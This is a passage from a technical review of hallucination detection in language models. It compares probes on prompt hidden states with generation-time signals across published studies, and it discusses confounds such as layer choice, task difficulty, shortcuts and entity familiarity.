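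The result still limits how large the gap can be. If the new detector scores higher on the prompt than the plain probe does on the answer, then moving the new detector from answer to prompt must lower its score by less than the new design gains over the plain probe. For the 0.6B model on trivia, the design gains only 0.027, so the gap is smaller than that unless this is the one combination in which the prompt detector didn't win. For the 32B model on trivia, the limit is a much looser 0.113. Mrykhin and Malykh give the prompt scores only as a chart, so the limits are more useful here than the exact gaps.

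The choice of layer can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues compared seven rules for choosing the layer, keeping the answers, the token and the type of probe the same. Averaged over five question sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.603 to 0.725 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the rule, and from 0.739 to 0.853 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Both ranges are wider than any average gap in the first table. Researchers who choose the best layer for the answer probe but use a fixed layer for the prompt probe could therefore find a gap of 0.1 even if neither probe is better.

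The best layers for predicting hallucination seem to be similar before and after the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the median best layer was 19 of 28 for the smallest model and 25 of 36 for the middle one at both positions. For the largest model, it was 53 of 64 before the answer and 57 after.

### Where the answer ends

How well an answer probe works also depends on which token it reads, and the last token can be a poor choice. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. It first answers no, then adds that both are American, and concludes that the answer is yes. In other examples, it repeats itself or drifts to a related subject. Their experiments cut answers off at 30 tokens, and this model often kept writing until it reached the limit.

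They therefore tried reading at the end of the first sentence, which a simple rule can find without a second model. This improved the average AUROC of every detector they tested. The improvement was much larger for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence anyway.

A small gap can occur because the prompt contains most of the evidence or because the answer probe is reading the wrong token. The second cause may well explain the last row of the first table, where the prompt probe does slightly better.

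### Probes against the model's own confidence

That row comes from Roy and colleagues, who tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. They trained linear probes before the first answer token and at each of the next four tokens. They also measured output confidence, the product of the probabilities of the generated tokens, adjusted for length. Output confidence requires no training but can only be calculated once the answer is complete.

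| Model | Probe, before the answer | Probe, fourth token | Best probe reported | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
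| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Roy and colleagues conclude that the probe does best before the first token in some of the larger models. They also conclude that output confidence beats even the best probe by 0.023 to 0.101 in every model with at least 410 million parameters.

The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. The drop from the prompt to the fourth token has a p-value of 0.012 for Pythia-1.4B, 0.038 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.054 for GPT-2 XL. Running seven tests makes a false positive more likely, so a correction for multiple tests is appropriate. Roy and colleagues write that the Pythia-1.4B result would remain significant under the Holm–Bonferroni correction. But that method requires the smallest of seven p-values to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so none of the seven results remains significant.

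Even a real drop would be hard to interpret, because the probe may be applied to text that comes after the answer. Six of the seven models are base models, which tend to keep writing after answering, and a trivia answer may be finished by the fourth token.

Roy and colleagues' numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. Their best probe scores are supposed to be the highest across the five positions, yet for the larger models these exceed the score at position zero, where they say the signal is strongest. Their introduction gives the advantage of output confidence as 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the scores in their results give 0.101 and 0.081. Output confidence is ahead in both sets of figures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

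The second conclusion is better supported, at least for their set-up, because output confidence, a generation-time signal that needs no training, beats trained probes in all five of the larger models. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found nearly the opposite. Their soft-target prompt probe beat the average entropy of the answer's tokens in 13 of 15 combinations, sometimes by more than 0.2.

The amount of training data probably explains part of this. Roy and colleagues had about 400 questions to train each probe, so they had to compress the hidden states to fewer than 200 numbers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev had at least 6,000 questions. The tasks also differ. When a model copies a phrase from a passage, it may be confident about the wording even if it has picked the wrong phrase, so its output probabilities are less useful. On trivia questions without a passage, low confidence is a better sign that the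 model is guessing.

Confidence can be measured before the whole answer is generated. Yeom and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 3,000 short questions and found that the probability of the first token alone had an AUROC of 0.812, while the average log-probability of the whole answer had 0.806. The first token's probability is available at the end of prefill, so for this model, generating the full answer did not improve the confidence signal. Roy and colleagues didn't test the first token separately, but if the same held for their models, a large part of what they credit to generation would be available at position zero, from the output probabilities instead of a probe.

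### A score below chance

The largest reported gap, and the least credible, comes from an unreviewed forum post, which gives an AUROC of 0.462 from the prompt and 0.95 at the first answer token. At 0.462, the prompt probe ranks right answers as riskier than wrong ones slightly more often than not, so reversing its output would improve the score.

A score below 0.5 may be bad luck in a small test, as Pythia-160M's 0.481 probably is. It can also mean that something went wrong in training, such as the probe memorizing its training questions or someone reversing the labels. Cross-validation on a small dataset can also push scores below 0.5. If one test portion happens to contain many wrong answers, the remaining training data contains few, so the probe learns to predict low risk for the portion where errors are common.

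The jump to 0.95 makes it more likely that the first probe was poorly fitted and missed information that was there. The model chooses its first token using the last prompt token's hidden state, so if that state had no usable information about the answer, the next state should rarely have almost all of it.

### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison needs the same type of probe at both positions, trained on the same questions and labels, with equal effort spent on choosing the layer and settings. Singh's comparison meets these conditions best, because each probe is linear, reads one token and uses its own best layer. Yeom and colleagues also treat both positions alike, but only for multiple-choice answers. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's comparison qualifies if soft-target probes are compared only with each other, except for the repeated scores. Mrykhin and Malykh's eight wins out of nine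 don't qualify, and neither does the comparison of a trained probe with untrained confidence.

Using the same kind of probe on the prompt and the answer can still give a misleading gap if the probe is weak. Singh's comparison treats the two equally, but a linear probe on one token may miss more of the evidence in a long prompt than in a short answer. The answer probe should also have access to the prompt, as it does in *DRIFT*, because a real detector that waits for the answer would have both.

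In the comparisons that come closest to this standard, using signals from the answer usually raises the average AUROC by 0 to 0.08 for short phrases, and by almost nothing when a tuned model replies with a single letter. The gap occasionally exceeds 0.1 for individual models. The claim that generation-time signals do better is therefore mostly right for short answers, but the advantage is modest, and a better prompt probe can remove much of it. These findings apply mainly to greedy decoding and to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Roy and colleagues repeated their tests with sampled answers and report that the pattern was unchanged, but they don't give the scores.

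## Long answers, supplied documents and step-by-step reasoning

A short answer usually makes one claim, so one score per prompt is enough to describe its risk. A long answer may make dozens. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so about 64% of such biographies contain at least one error. A perfect prompt detector could predict this 64% risk before the model starts writing. But these biographies contain only one false claim on average, and the score doesn't identify which claims are false. Every claim gets the same score, so the detector's AUROC for separating true from false claims within an answer is 0.5.

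Length also makes "contains an error" a less useful label. If 3% of the claims in answers to one prompt are false, and 7% in answers to another, then 46% and 77% of answers with 20 claims contain an error. With 100 claims, this rises to 95% and 99.9%, so nearly every answer gets the same label even though the second prompt is more than twice as risky per claim. A prompt detector can still try to predict the share of false claims, but a detector has to read the answer to find which claims are false. Scores from KEEN, the probe that reads only an entity's name, correlated with the factuality of longer texts.

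### Detecting invented entities in long text

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score an answer token by token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because an entity occupies specific tokens, while a claim may span a whole sentence.

To get labels, the researchers collected long answers to prompts about people, scientific topics, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked the entities in each answer and looked for evidence. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a second check, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged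 16% of the unchanged entities.

The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe near the top of the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, since in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The stronger detector also trains LoRA adapters, small additions to the layers below the probe. The adapters can change what the model writes, though an extra training penalty keeps the change small. The training data came from five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

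The table gives AUROCs for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found its own tokens.

| Signal | Long factual answers (8B / 70B) | Long medical answers (8B / 70B) | Trivia (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 / 0.706 | 0.651 / 0.645 | 0.902 / 0.812 |
| Token entropy | 0.742 / 0.712 | 0.665 / 0.647 | 0.938 / 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 / 0.714 | 0.654 / 0.604 | 0.910 / 0.810 |
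| Linear probe | 0.854 / 0.867 | 0.856 / 0.873 | 0.918 / 0.948 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.894 / 0.905 | 0.896 / 0.906 | 0.965 / 0.983 |

Plain token entropy beats the linear probe on trivia for the smaller model, but falls far behind it on long answers. This is probably because long text can continue in many more ways, which raises entropy whether or not the next statement is true. Whether generation-time signals do better than prompt signals therefore depends on the signal, since token probabilities lose much of their value in long text and trained probes lose less.

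The LoRA probes still miss many hallucinated entities. At a threshold that flags 10% of the genuine entities, they find 68% to 72% of the hallucinated ones in the two long-answer sets. Obeso and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough for production use.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.87 probably also overstates how much reading the answer helps. The AUROC compares entities from different answers as well as entities from the same one. A prompt that asks for citations on an obscure subject will probably produce more invented entities than one about a famous person, so a score based only on the prompt should also get above 0.5, though the study did not test one. The labels may favour the probe too. A real but obscure entity can be labelled as hallucinated if the search finds too little about it, so a probe that had only learned to recognize obscure names would get credit for flagging it.

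Linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and training on more trivia did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on trivia. Obeso and colleagues also had one model process another model's answers, and the first model's LoRA probe usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04. Any model with similar knowledge must therefore be able to recover much of the signal from the text, without access to the generator's internal states.

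### The first wrong token and the ones after it

Signals based on token probabilities are strongest at the first token of a hallucinated passage. Snel and Oh (2025) showed this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents in which human annotators marked every unsupported passage. They recomputed the token probabilities for four of the models that wrote the answers, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. At the first token of a hallucinated passage, entropy separated hallucinated from supported tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. At later tokens, every probability-based signal they tried had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5.

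The likely reason is that the model makes a real choice only once. When it is about to name the capital of Myanmar, several cities are plausible and the entropy is high. Once it has written "Yan", the rest of "Yangon" is almost certain, so its confidence in "gon" reflects the spelling of the name, not whether the claim is true. The entropy at the first wrong token also comes from the hidden state one position earlier, so a detector could in principle flag the error just before it appears.

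The 0.8 probably overstates slightly how well the signal detects hallucination. Snel and Oh compare the first hallucinated token with supported tokens of all kinds, including word endings and parts of fixed phrases, where the model has few plausible options. The first token of a correct name or number also tends to have high entropy, so part of the score may come from detecting the start of a specific detail, whether or not it is correct. When Obeso and colleagues compared entities only with other entities, entropy reached 0.74 and 0.71 on long factual answers, though they used different answers, generated without source documents. Snel and Oh also found that the signal at the first token varied a lot between responses.

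Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, measured how long the errors in RAGTruth last. A word is hallucinated 0.6% of the time when the word before it is supported, and 90.2% of the time when the word before it is hallucinated. It is therefore sensible for a detector that flags one token to treat the next ones as more suspect. The figures are weaker evidence that one mistake causes another, because the annotators marked whole phrases, and a single invented date or street address takes up several words.

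### When one mistake leads to another

The best-known evidence that a wrong answer can lead a model to make further false claims comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The study used three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly. The models then justified their wrong answers with explanations that contained at least one more false claim. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the false claims that the models could recognize, which followed from the answers they had already given.

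*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a mechanism in which a model learns which sequences of tokens tend to occur together, so each sequence already in the text makes associated sequences more likely. In one of its examples, a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. On this account, a false statement the model makes early in an answer has the same effect as a false premise in the prompt. Akarlar's patching results also suggest this, though they have the weaknesses already described.

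Later research has treated snowballing as one possible cause of errors in long answers among several. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) sets out three hypotheses for why longer responses are less accurate:

- Errors propagate, as in snowballing.
- The model has to keep track of more and more preceding text.
- The model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to add details it is less sure of.

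If long answers go wrong mostly because models run out of reliable facts, a prompt detector could estimate the risk from how many reliable facts the model has about the topic and how long an answer the prompt requests. If they go wrong mostly because early errors lead to later ones, the risk depends heavily on whether the first error occurs. The 2023 experiment shows that this snowballing occurs, but it used questions chosen to produce it, so it does not measure how much snowballing contributes to errors in ordinary long answers.

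Snowballing also concentrates errors in fewer biographies. Suppose the 20 claims form five groups of four, and the claims in a group are either all true or all false. Each claim is still false 5% of the time, and biographies still average one false claim. But now only 23% of biographies contain an error, and those that do have at least four. A prompt score for the average risk per claim therefore does not distinguish between many answers with one mistake each and a few answers that are badly wrong.

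### Answers based on supplied documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The model may still write things that the documents do not support. In one study, these errors seem much easier to detect from the response than from the prompt. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.522 to 0.524 from the last prompt token, which is close to guessing, and 0.879 to 0.894 from the average hidden state of the response. The ranges cover four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

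The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. The prompt figure comes from cross-validation on 5,000 training examples, while the response figure comes from a probe trained on all 15,090 and scored on a separate test set. When tested the same way as the prompt probe, the response probe reaches 0.733 to 0.803, so the gap is 0.21 to 0.28 rather than the 0.36 found by subtracting the two figures. A probe that reads only the second-to-last token of the response reaches 0.632 to 0.703, so averaging over the response accounts for a good part of the gap.

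Rathmayr and colleagues' probes use the hidden states of a second model, the observer, rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. The observer receives the documents, the question and a finished answer, and generates no text itself. At the last prompt token, its hidden state contains no information about the answer or which model wrote it. RAGTruth contains six answers to each prompt, one from each of six models, and the share of answers with unsupported content ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B. A probe that uses only the observer's hidden state at the last prompt token must give all six answers the same score.

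A generator's own prompt state differs from an observer's because it produces the probabilities for the first token of the generator's answer. Rathmayr and colleagues say that the observer should be expected to perform near chance, and they did not test a generator's own states. Their result of 0.52 is therefore not evidence that a model's prompt state fails to reflect its own risk of hallucinating.

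The prompt probe's score is a little low even for an observer. RAGTruth includes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, with hallucination rates ranging from 17.8% to 64.3% across these tasks. A detector that recognized only the task would score about 0.73 on the test set, by the formula for a prompt detector's ceiling. Either the 5,000 examples had a different mix of tasks, or the prompt probe missed differences between tasks that should have been easy to detect.

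The same differences between tasks and generators also raise the response scores. The best observer's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks, and to 0.857 when averaged over the six generators.

Itkin did use the generator's own hidden states, but they performed poorly even during generation. For answers written by Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, a linear probe that scored each token reached only 0.543 and 0.574. A recurrent network that read the whole sequence of hidden states in both directions reached 0.637 and 0.631. Itkin's main detector reached 0.770 and 0.833 on the same answers without using the generator's hidden states. It combines 33 measurements, such as overlap with the document, contradictions found by a separate model and word probabilities from a small outside model.

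Itkin's conclusion that the generator does not "know" it is hallucinating goes too far, partly because scoring individual tokens is much harder than judging a complete response. Snel and Oh's findings show how low a token-level score can be even when there is a useful signal. If one hallucinated token in ten is the first of its passage, and the AUROC is 0.8 for these first tokens and 0.52 for the rest, the overall AUROC is about 0.55. Such a detector would look nearly worthless on Itkin's measure but could still catch many errors as they begin.

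The linear probe may also have been too flexible for its training data, since it took 16,384 numbers per token from four layers at once. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, probes with too many free parameters had AUROCs 0.09 to 0.20 lower on new examples than on their training examples. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Itkin also tried each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers separately on a smaller test set, and the best reached only 0.527.

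CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found a much stronger signal in an older study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023). They probed Llama-2-13B as it wrote news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions from supplied text. They report F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. For whole responses, their best probes scored 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 on the three tasks. Random flagging at the best possible rate scored 0.43, 0.79 and 0.71, and an expert human annotator scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79.

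The probes could also locate errors. Their F1 for marking hallucinated passages was 0.55 for summaries and 0.56 for restaurant descriptions, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random flagging. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a generator's states contain almost no token-level information about hallucination. But the probes transferred badly between tasks, so they may have relied on features specific to each dataset. Probes on Llama models of other sizes worked about as well when those models processed the same responses, which again suggests that much of the signal is in the text.

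None of these three studies trained a probe on the generator's own state at the end of the prompt. They show that a detector can find unsupported content in a document-based answer after the answer is written, but not how much of the risk a detector would have caught from the prompt alone. The closest available comparison used short answers from supplied passages, where the average gap was below 0.1.

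### Before and during step-by-step reasoning

In *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025), signals during step-by-step reasoning improved surprisingly little on signals in the prompt. A larger improvement should be possible because a model may write hundreds of tokens of working before it states an answer.

Afzal and colleagues had two models solve maths problems step by step with greedy decoding. They trained a small neural network to predict from one hidden state whether the final answer would be correct, first at the end of the prompt and then after each tenth of the solution. Half of the solutions in each set were correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent.

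| Model | Problems | Before reasoning | 10% | 50% | 90% | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school exams | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
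| Mistral-7B | Chinese school exams | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

Average accuracy across the six rows is 68.2% before the reasoning starts, 69.8% when nine tenths of it is available and 74.0% at the end. Most of the improvement comes in the last tenth, when the model states its answer. With 1,000 test problems per row, the margin of error is about three points, so the changes before the last tenth are mostly noise.

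The largest jump, for Mistral on AQuA, occurs because Mistral often ends a wrong solution by writing that none of the options matches its result. BERT, an older text classifier that used only the text, also reached 71.8% with the complete solution. The signal does arise during generation, but only at the very end, where a reader could spot it too.

The high scores before the reasoning starts are also questionable. BERT reached 69.1% on Llama's Olympiad problems using only the question, compared with 76.4% for the hidden states, so much of the risk can be detected from the wording. Solutions were also limited to 512 tokens, and Llama's Olympiad solutions averaged 402, so some were probably cut off before reaching an answer. If so, a probe could score well by predicting which problems need long solutions.

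Two other studies also find an early signal. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports that linear probes can predict eventual correctness after a few reasoning tokens. Their accuracy on harder questions appears to drop later, but David attributes this to selection. Easy problems finish early and leave the sample, so later measurements contain mostly hard ones. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), in a test on just 86 questions, reports AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 after a fifth of the response, for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With the full response, the AUROCs are 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90, so only the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained much from the rest of the response.

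### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

An early signal could mean that the reasoning has already started to go wrong, or that the problem is hard, which was true before the reasoning began. Telling these apart requires comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measures how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a reasoning model's answer is correct. It covers 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. The researchers predicted whether each attempt was correct using only the results of other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, they used the result of just one other attempt. The prediction used neither the question nor the reasoning, and its AUROC was 0.873. Published probes that read a model's internal states during reasoning have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, so a probe in that range may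 have learned little more than which problems are hard.

*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. Its predictors did well on held-out questions in the usual evaluation, but their AUROC dropped sharply in this comparison.

The most detailed figures are for agents, models that work through a task over many turns using tools such as a code editor. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) analysed about 80,000 attempts at programming tasks by three Llama 3 models. Their detector used features of the run so far, such as error messages and repetition. The table gives its AUROC over all runs, then over pairs of runs by the same model on the same task.

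| What the detector uses | All runs | Same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the failure rate of other runs on the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The last row is the purest example of the third view, because it gives a very good estimate of the risk but no information about which run will fail. The values in the right-hand column, which measure what generation adds, grow slowly. Part of that growth may come from a change in the sample, since more than half of the runs had ended before turn 20 and the rows therefore do not cover exactly the same runs.

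In a second collection of 67,074 runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC for runs on the same task did not grow, staying between 0.494 and 0.501 from turn 2 to turn 20. Probes on the hidden states of two other models were also weak early in the run. Kirin's 74% for pairs of attempts at the same logic puzzle is well above all of these figures, but it comes from far fewer pairs.

It is unclear why the two collections differ. Using the same eight features for both changed the Llama results by at most 0.035, so the choice of features is not the main reason. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the signal within a task is generally stronger for weaker agents, perhaps because their failures are more obvious, with repeated errors and loops that a simple detector can count.

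## What prompt detectors actually read

On programming tasks, the failure rate of other runs predicted failure very well without any hidden-state data. A prompt probe could similarly score well by recognizing questions that usually get wrong answers, even if it detected no gap in the model's knowledge.

### Other explanations for a good score

Suppose a probe gives the Myanmar question a high risk score. The model's link between Myanmar and its capital may be weak, which is what the probe is meant to detect. But the probe may have learned something simpler:

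- Questions that need several facts or steps go wrong more often.
- The model is worse at geography than at film.
- The model makes more mistakes about obscure people and places.
- Open questions are harder to get right by luck than yes-or-no questions.
- The wording is typical of a dataset on which the model does badly.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) identifies several such shortcuts in common question sets. On Mintaka, one of these sets, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of questions that ask for a number. Incomplete reference answers create another shortcut. One dataset asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. The answer "mathematics" therefore counts as a hallucination, and a probe can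 learn that questions about someone's field tend to get that label.

A hypothetical example shows how much a shortcut can help a probe. A researcher pools 1,000 trivia questions, of which the model gets 20% wrong, with 1,000 exam questions, of which it gets 80% wrong. The probe can detect only which set a question came from, so it gives every trivia question a risk of 0.2 and every exam question a risk of 0.8. The model gives 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones in total, so there are a million ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one.

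| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Trivia | 640,000 | Wrong answer |
| Exam | Exam | 160,000 | Tie |
| Trivia | Trivia | 160,000 | Tie |
| Trivia | Exam | 40,000 | Right answer |

Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.80 across both sets but 0.5 within either one. Good calibration doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The probe's scores are perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are wrong.

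Most studies of prompt probes train and test on one dataset at a time, which removes this shortcut. But a single dataset can also contain easy and hard groups. ParaRel, a collection of facts in 31 subject areas, is an extreme case, because Llama-3-8B gets nearly everything right in some areas and nearly everything wrong in others.

### Detectors that use only the text

One way to measure the effect of shortcuts is to train a detector without access to the model's hidden states. Seo and colleagues used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which is large enough to recognize a topic but too small to store many facts. They trained a classifier on the encoder's output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, and compared it with a small neural network trained on Llama's hidden states from before it answered.

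They then removed some of the shortcuts and repeated the comparison. For ParaRel and Explain (requests to explain something, such as a novel), they tested on topics absent from training. For HotpotQA, they dropped two-choice questions. For Mintaka, they dropped yes-or-no and number questions and also held out topics.

| Question set | Text only | Hidden states | Text only, shortcuts reduced | Hidden states, shortcuts reduced |
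|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.575 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.554 | 0.732 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.686 |

(A second table in the study gives 0.684 for the first HotpotQA figure. That is the score of a different dataset, HaluEval, so it is probably a copying error.)

A detector given only the question text achieves most of the original detectors' performance. On ParaRel, it reaches an AUROC of 0.83 without access to the model, so the 0.89 reported for hidden states is weaker evidence than it seems that they reflect missing knowledge. The hidden states still score higher in every column, by 0.06 to 0.15 before the shortcuts are reduced and by 0.07 to 0.18 afterwards, so they do contain some information that the small encoder cannot get from the question.

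That difference probably overestimates what is specific to the model, because a stronger text encoder would do better than this one. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used one of OpenAI's large text-embedding models instead. On TriviaQA, a detector using its embeddings outperformed a prompt probe for five of the six language models they tested, with an average AUROC of 0.81 versus 0.78. The comparison somewhat favored the text detector, though, because it used logistic regression, while the probe used only the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers.

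On maths and programming questions, linear prompt probes beat simple text baselines in some cases but not others. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares these probes with TF-IDF, which represents a question by its words and gives rare words more weight. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on maths, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF. But for a DeepSeek-R1 model on programming tasks, TF-IDF scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths, question length alone scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68. A prompt probe's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without a text baseline for the same questions.

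### Errors that look like recall

The fame of the entity is the hardest of these explanations to separate from knowledge, because models know more about famous people. The known-entity features in Gemma respond to how familiar the model is with an entity. Separating familiarity from knowledge requires testing cases where the model is familiar with the entity but still gets the answer wrong.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. A model that has little information about an obscure person may name a birthplace almost at random. A model trained on a lot of text about Barack Obama and Chicago may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although the right answer is Honolulu. Naming Yangon as the capital of Myanmar looks like the same kind of mistake as answering "Chicago", since the city and the country really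 are strongly associated.

They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They called the error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind from Llama's right answers.

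| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last prompt token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views predict unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe does, which suggests that much of the probe's success there comes from detecting how obscure the subject is. Neither page views nor the model's confidence helps predict associated errors. The probe scores 0.69 on these, well above chance, so it detects something besides fame, but the signal is weak.

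The sorting rule exaggerates the contrast somewhat. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject's name more than the average right answer does, so associated errors are by definition the ones that most resemble strong recall. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees part of the similarity. They also disrupted the hidden states directly, without using attention, and again found that associated errors behaved like right answers.

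This matters more when people ask about popular subjects. Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects. A test set full of obscure subjects will therefore make a prompt probe look better than it would on questions about well-known ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, and much less whether the result is true. That fits the first view for obscure entities and explains why the Myanmar question is a hard case for that view.

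### Testing a probe on a different dataset

A probe that has learned patterns specific to one dataset should score much worse on another. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three question sets and tested them on the third.

| Held-out set | Linear probe | With learned prompt vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.512 | 0.527 |
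| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.568 | 0.516 |

These scores are close to chance. However, the three sets require very different answers: a name, a letter and written-out reasoning. The hidden states before the answer would therefore differ even if the underlying risk were the same. Mrykhin and Malykh also don't state whether this test used the prompt or the finished answer, though they used the finished answer by default. The result is evidence that hidden-state probes in general transfer badly between very different tasks.

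Prompt probes transfer much better between similar tasks. Bhatnagar and colleagues' question-only probe transferred well, but three of their four datasets contain short factual questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report the most informative transfer test, because they included the text baseline. They trained the probe and the baseline on TriviaQA and tested both on other question sets. The table averages the published scores over six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

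| Test set | Text only | Prompt probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text detector does better than the prompt probe on the questions it was trained on, but worse on four of the five new sets. This is good evidence that the prompt probe doesn't only recognize TriviaQA's topics or wording. The probe scores 0.83 on arithmetic, even though training on trivia gives it no obvious way to learn which sums are hard. Training it on 2,560 questions gives about the same performance as using the full training set of more than 48,000.

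The transfer doesn't rule out that the probe measures familiarity. A trivia question, a city and a notable person can all be more or less familiar to a model, so a probe that measured familiarity would work on all three. For Mistral-7B, one of the models, the highest-scoring right answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But its answer for A. A. Milne also scored high, although it gave his birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. Cheang and colleagues would predict this pattern, in which answers about familiar people can score high even when they are wrong.

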